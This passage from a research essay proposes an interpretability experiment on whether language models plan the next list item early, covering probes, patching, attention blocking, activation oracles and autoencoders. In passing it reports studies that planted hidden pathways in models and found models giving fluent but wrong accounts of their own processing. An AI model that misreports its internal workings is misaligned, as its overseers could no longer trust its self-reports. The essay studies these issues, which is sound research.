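Experiments that instruct a model to do a side task while it copies a sentence show that it can hold or even calculate something that it doesn't write. They are weaker evidence that a model prepares the next item in ordinary text, partly because copying is easy. The whole sentence is in the prompt, so most tokens are predictable. A model that writes its own sentence has to choose its words, which may leave less capacity for a second task.

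The larger comparison of open models tested this objection by replacing the copying task with increasingly difficult algebra problems. Accuracy fell as the problems became harder, but the models still represented the word they were told to think about, and the instruction didn't reduce their accuracy. Lack of capacity is therefore probably not the main obstacle, at least for a single concept. The results of Gurnee and colleagues with two side tasks suggest that capacity could be an obstacle when the model has to calculate the next item.

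A more important difference is that an instruction tells the model to do two things at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that the readout depends heavily on the question, even when the text is the same. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to predict the next word of a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable word, but "past" never appeared in the readout. If they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was still reading the passage. The model evidently brings some information into its J-space only when a task requires it.

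In the packing-list task, the model has to write a fruit first and then a tool. The mention of a tool in the prompt may keep the concept active, but the model can also wait and look back at the prompt when it reaches the second item. Waiting doesn't work if the instruction is to think about tools while writing the name of a fruit, because the model can comply only by representing tools early. Success on such a task shows that the model can prepare early, but gives no reason to think it would do so when it could look back instead.

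## How to test whether a model closes one item while planning the next

A list written in response to an ordinary request would be a better test than an instructed side task of whether a model starts work on the next item early. None of the studies described so far combined decoding, patching and attention blocking on such a list. The experiment proposed below combines all three.

### Two first topics and two second topics

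A researcher could ask the model for two items of one sentence each, separated by a line break, because the packing list is too short for this test. The first item is about bees or glass and the second is about volcanoes or chess, which gives four combinations. Each first topic is paired equally often with each second topic, so the first doesn't predict the second. One set of four topics would show little about lists in general, so the researcher would need several dozen sets.

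The prompt also tells the model to begin each item with "One thing worth knowing is that", so the first six words of the second item are the same for every topic. Information about volcanoes at the break then helps only with later tokens. Without this rule, the first word after the break might be "Volcanoes", and the information would be ordinary next-token prediction. Even with the rule, the model might still compute the information at the break, because the word after a break usually depends on the topic in ordinary text.

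The experiment needs two versions of the prompt. The named version gives both topics, which makes it easy to build matched pairs. However, the model can attend to "volcanoes" in the prompt at any time, and the word can prime related words. Nainani and Watts left such cases undecided for the same reason.

In the free version, the prompt names the first topic and lets the model choose volcanoes or chess for the second. Both words are equally available in the prompt, so the model can't look up the second topic there. If its activations favour one of them before it starts writing the second item, it has probably started to choose.

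The choice of topic has to vary between lists, or a probe has nothing to decode. Activations depend only on the text so far, so the researcher would vary the prompt's wording and the order of the two options. A model may tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the probe has to predict the topic better than a guess based on the prompt's wording. The researcher can also stop the model at any token and let it finish the list 50 times. If about half of the continuations are about chess, one of the two options, the model had not settled on a topic at that token.

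### Decoding the second topic

If the break is position 0, the researcher examines positions −10 to 5. A model with 40 layers has 16 × 40 = 640 activations per list at these positions. For each combination of position and layer, the researcher trains a linear probe on lists that start with bees to distinguish volcanoes from chess, then tests it on lists that start with glass.

Lists from the same prompt are nearly copies of each other, so they should not be split between the training and test sets. Similarly, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) never tested a probe on a written-out chain of reasoning it had been trained on, because the activations within one chain are strongly correlated.

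The probe also needs a control task, the same test with random labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measured for part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

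The two probes are about equally accurate, but the neural network is also much better at learning arbitrary labels. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. In the list experiment, the researcher should therefore compare positions by selectivity as well as accuracy.

The original control task gives each word one random label, so it doesn't work at line breaks, where the token is always the same. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes the related criticism that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in the control task, so a probe that only memorises words does best.

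Two other controls suit this experiment better. If the researcher trains a single probe for all 16 positions, giving each position a random label shows how much the probe gains from recognising the position. Shuffling the real labels among the lists at one position shows how accurate the probe is when the labels are unrelated to the lists.

### Patching in the other topic

To find out whether the model uses what the probe finds, the researcher runs it on "bees, then volcanoes" and on "bees, then chess", with exactly the same first item in both. In the named version, the two texts then differ only in the second topic's name. In the free version, they differ only in the order of the options, and the researcher keeps the pairs in which the model chose differently. The researcher copies activations from the chess run into the volcano run and lets the model write the second item. Two measures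 matter:

switch rate = share of second items about chess with the patch − share without it

damage = average, over the remaining tokens of the first item, of (loss with the patch − loss without it)

The damage measure shows whether the two items are separable at a position. If a patch at position −4 changes the second item to chess but leaves the end of the bee sentence as probable as before, the activation there contained information about the second item that the model did not need in order to finish the first.

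The crossed design also allows the reverse test. Activations from a "glass, then volcanoes" run should disturb the end of the bee sentence, but the second item should still be about volcanoes. This comparison is rougher because the first sentences in the two runs have different words at position −4. Still, if both tests succeed, that would be strong evidence that the model uses one position for both items.

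A patch might also change the topic just by disturbing the model. *Where's the Plan?* tested for this by replacing the activation at the rhyme word with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These replacements produced the new rhyme rarely, if at all. The list experiment needs the same two controls. Its error margins should come from resampling whole sets of topics, since lists on the same topics are not independent.

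The researcher should also choose the best positions on one half of the topic sets and measure the effect on the other half. Mehrafarin and Konstas show how much selection can matter. They copied activations from runs with written-out reasoning into runs where the model had to answer directly, and recorded which ones led to the correct answer. For each question, they then combined the successful and unsuccessful activations into a direction. When they turned the activation before the answer to point in this direction, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on direct answers rose from 46% to 85%. Some of this gain is to be expected, because they needed the correct answer to each question to find its direction.

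### Blocking attention to the break and the prompt

Attention blocking removes a route that information could take between tokens. Before the model turns its attention scores into weights, the software sets the scores for certain earlier tokens to minus infinity. Those tokens then get a weight of zero, and the other tokens share all the weight.

The researcher first blocks attention from all tokens after the break to the break itself, in every layer. The researcher then restores that attention and instead blocks attention to the part of the prompt that gives the second topic and to the rest of the prompt after it, because those later tokens may already contain a copy of the topic. Finally, the researcher blocks attention to both the break and the prompt, because the model may use either one when the other is blocked, as Gemma3 27B did with the line break and the rhyme word.

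If the second item is still about volcanoes when the model can't attend to the part of the prompt that mentions them, the topic must have been available in the first item or at the break. If the topic disappears, the model may have needed to get it from the prompt, or losing part of its instructions may have disrupted its output. Blocking an equally long part of the prompt that doesn't mention volcanoes would help distinguish these explanations.

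### What four hypotheses predict

| Hypothesis | Decoding the second topic | Patches that change the second item | Blocking the break | Blocking the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model switches at the break | Sharp rise at position 0, little before | The break alone | Topic lost, unless the model looks it up again | Topic kept |
| One position serves two goals | Clear signal at a position before the break, alongside the first topic | That position alone, with little damage to the first item | Topic kept | Topic kept |
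| The work is spread over several positions | Weak signal at many positions | Only several positions together | Topic mostly kept | Topic kept, perhaps less often |
| The model looks back and stores no plan | Named version: possible anywhere, through priming. Free version: no clear choice until the second item | None from −10 to 0 | Topic kept | Topic lost |

Real results could be a mixture. A model might do a little of the planning before the break and most of it at the break, or it might use a stored plan for some topics and look back at the earlier text for others.

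The table also shows why decoding alone can't settle the question. Pochinkov and colleagues found a sharp rise at the paragraph break, but their prompts named both topics, so the rise fits both a switch at the break and look-back.

### A case with invented numbers

Suppose the experiment gives the following results. All the figures are invented.

| Measurement (invented figures) | Named version | Free version |
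|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at position −5 (guessing: 50%) | 74% | 52% |
| Probe accuracy at the break | 97% | 81% |
| Switch rate, patching position −5 | 1% | 2% |
| Switch rate, patching the break | 6% | 48% |
| Switch rate, patching positions −10 to 0 together | 11% | 55% |
| Original topic kept, break blocked | 96% | 61% |
| Original topic kept, prompt blocked | 70% | 78% |
| Original topic kept, both blocked | 9% | 7% |

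In the named version, the probe's 74% at position −5 probably reflects the word "volcanoes" in the prompt, so it isn't good evidence that the model starts on volcanoes at least five tokens early. In the free version, where the prompt doesn't settle the topic, the probe at that position does hardly better than guessing. Patching position −5 also has almost no effect in either version, which supports this explanation.

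In the named version, the model mostly gets the second item's topic from the prompt. Blocking the break has little effect, and patching it rarely changes the topic. But when the model can't access the prompt, 70% of the second items are still on the right topic, so it must have a usable copy of the topic elsewhere, which it normally doesn't need.

In the free version, the prompt has no single topic for the model to look up, and patching the break changes the second item in about half of the lists. Also patching the ten tokens before the break has little further effect. When the model can't attend to the break, it can return to the two options and choose again, and it would often pick the same one by chance, which would explain the 61%.

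If this hypothetical model has to choose its second item, it does so at the break; otherwise, it looks back at the earlier text. It shows no sign of working on the second item while it writes the first.

### Patches that work for the wrong reason

After a patch at the break, the activations there come from a text about chess, while everything before them comes from a text about volcanoes. The model would never produce this combination itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the expected output appears for the wrong reason.

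To measure this problem, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stay inactive on ordinary test prompts but can activate when an intervention pushes the model's activations too far. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

One common check is to measure how far the changed activation lies from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", this check was worse than chance at identifying misleading successes, because they tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. A more reliable check is to keep later neurons within the range they have in natural runs and measure how much of the effect remains. But this often failed when the hidden pathway used an unusual combination of neurons that were each within their normal range.

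The danger was greatest for interventions that a search procedure had optimised to produce the desired output. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusually active neurons. The list experiment should therefore use plain patches from closely matched runs where possible, and results from optimised or strongly amplified vectors deserve more suspicion.

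### Effects that a single patch misses

A failed intervention can be misleading too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that several circuits may produce the same behaviour. If blocking the break changes nothing, the model may never have used the break, or it may have relied on the prompt instead once the break was blocked.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case with two such routes. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491. It had already computed this answer while reading the question, and at the end it attended to both answers, but more strongly to its own.

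If the tool had also returned 491, removing either source might have changed nothing. The conflict between them showed which one had more influence. Patching creates the same kind of conflict when it puts information about chess at the break while the prompt is still about volcanoes. If the patch has no effect, the researcher should repeat it with the prompt blocked to see whether the model can then use the information at the break.

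A plan spread over many positions or components is also easy to miss. In Gemma-3-27B, for example, some attention heads changed the rhyme only when patched together. The researcher should therefore start by patching all positions from −10 to 0 together and, if this has an effect, divide them into smaller groups. Testing single positions first could wrongly suggest that none of them matters.

Averaging can also hide an effect. When Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged their directions over all the questions in a task, the gain in accuracy disappeared. If plans are just as specific to each list, a "chess" vector averaged across lists could fail even where a patch from a matched run works.

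### Decoders that answer in sentences

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher could ask it at each position what the second item will be about, whereas a probe can only find what it has labels for. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and add a question after them. They train the oracle partly by having it predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations.

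This training complicates the list experiment. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* warns of "text inversion", where the oracle works out the surrounding text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. In the named version, an oracle that recovers the prompt can correctly answer "volcanoes" even if the model has no plan. The free version reduces this problem because the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

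Oracles also fabricate answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that theirs often guesses wrong and answers even when its confidence is low. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that repeated sampling helps on a task where the oracle has to name a secret word. The oracle was right 46.6% of the time, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases.

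Bauer and colleagues also recommend giving the oracle activations from at least 20 tokens. This can improve its answers but makes the oracle much less useful for finding which token contains the plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders, which work without questions. One network describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. On the carrot couplet, the description of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers edited the description to fit "mouse" and "house", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and used the difference between the two results to steer the model at the break. The rhyme changed about half the time. One possible reason they give for the failures is that the plan may be "diffuse across tokens".

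In the list experiment, a researcher could change "volcanoes" to "chess" in the same way. But the descriptions contain many false claims, including quotations from text that doesn't exist. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims about themes are plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues place more trust in claims that recur at several tokens, since these are more often true. A researcher who followed that rule would place less trust in claims about a plan that exists only at the break.

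Accurately rebuilding the activations doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that was first trained on deliberately false descriptions. After full training, 99.3% of its claims were implausible, yet it explained 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained autoencoder.

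Both tools are therefore better for suggesting what to test than for confirming it, so any second topic found with them still needs to be tested by patching. A grader who doesn't know the position or the actual second item should decide which topic each description mentions, so that vague descriptions aren't counted as successes.

### What weight the model's own account deserves

Asking the model when it chose its second topic would be much simpler but unreliable, because a model can give a fluent and wrong account of its own processing, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with addition. The timing of the question also matters. A question asked before the second item may itself cause the model to choose, and if the researcher waits until afterwards, the model can read what it wrote and invent a plausible history.

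*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B can report changes to its own activations. The researchers added a concept vector at the tokens of a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy reached 97.3%. But the vector raised the tendency to answer "yes" just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, so the apparent detection was only a general shift towards "yes".

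The model did better on a question where this shift couldn't help. When it had to name which of ten sentences contained the injection, it was right up to 88% of the time for injections in early layers, but no better than chance beyond layer 8. A model's answers can therefore contain some information about its activations, but locating a vector researchers added is different from reporting when its own plan formed.

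A model's statement such as "I was already thinking about volcanoes" is very weak evidence of early planning on its own. It would be stronger evidence if the model's reports changed to match the patches. To test this, the researcher could patch chess into the break in the free version and ask, before the second item begins, which topic comes next. If the model answered "chess", the patch might only have made that word more likely, so it would be better to ask whether the next topic is the first or the second option in the prompt.
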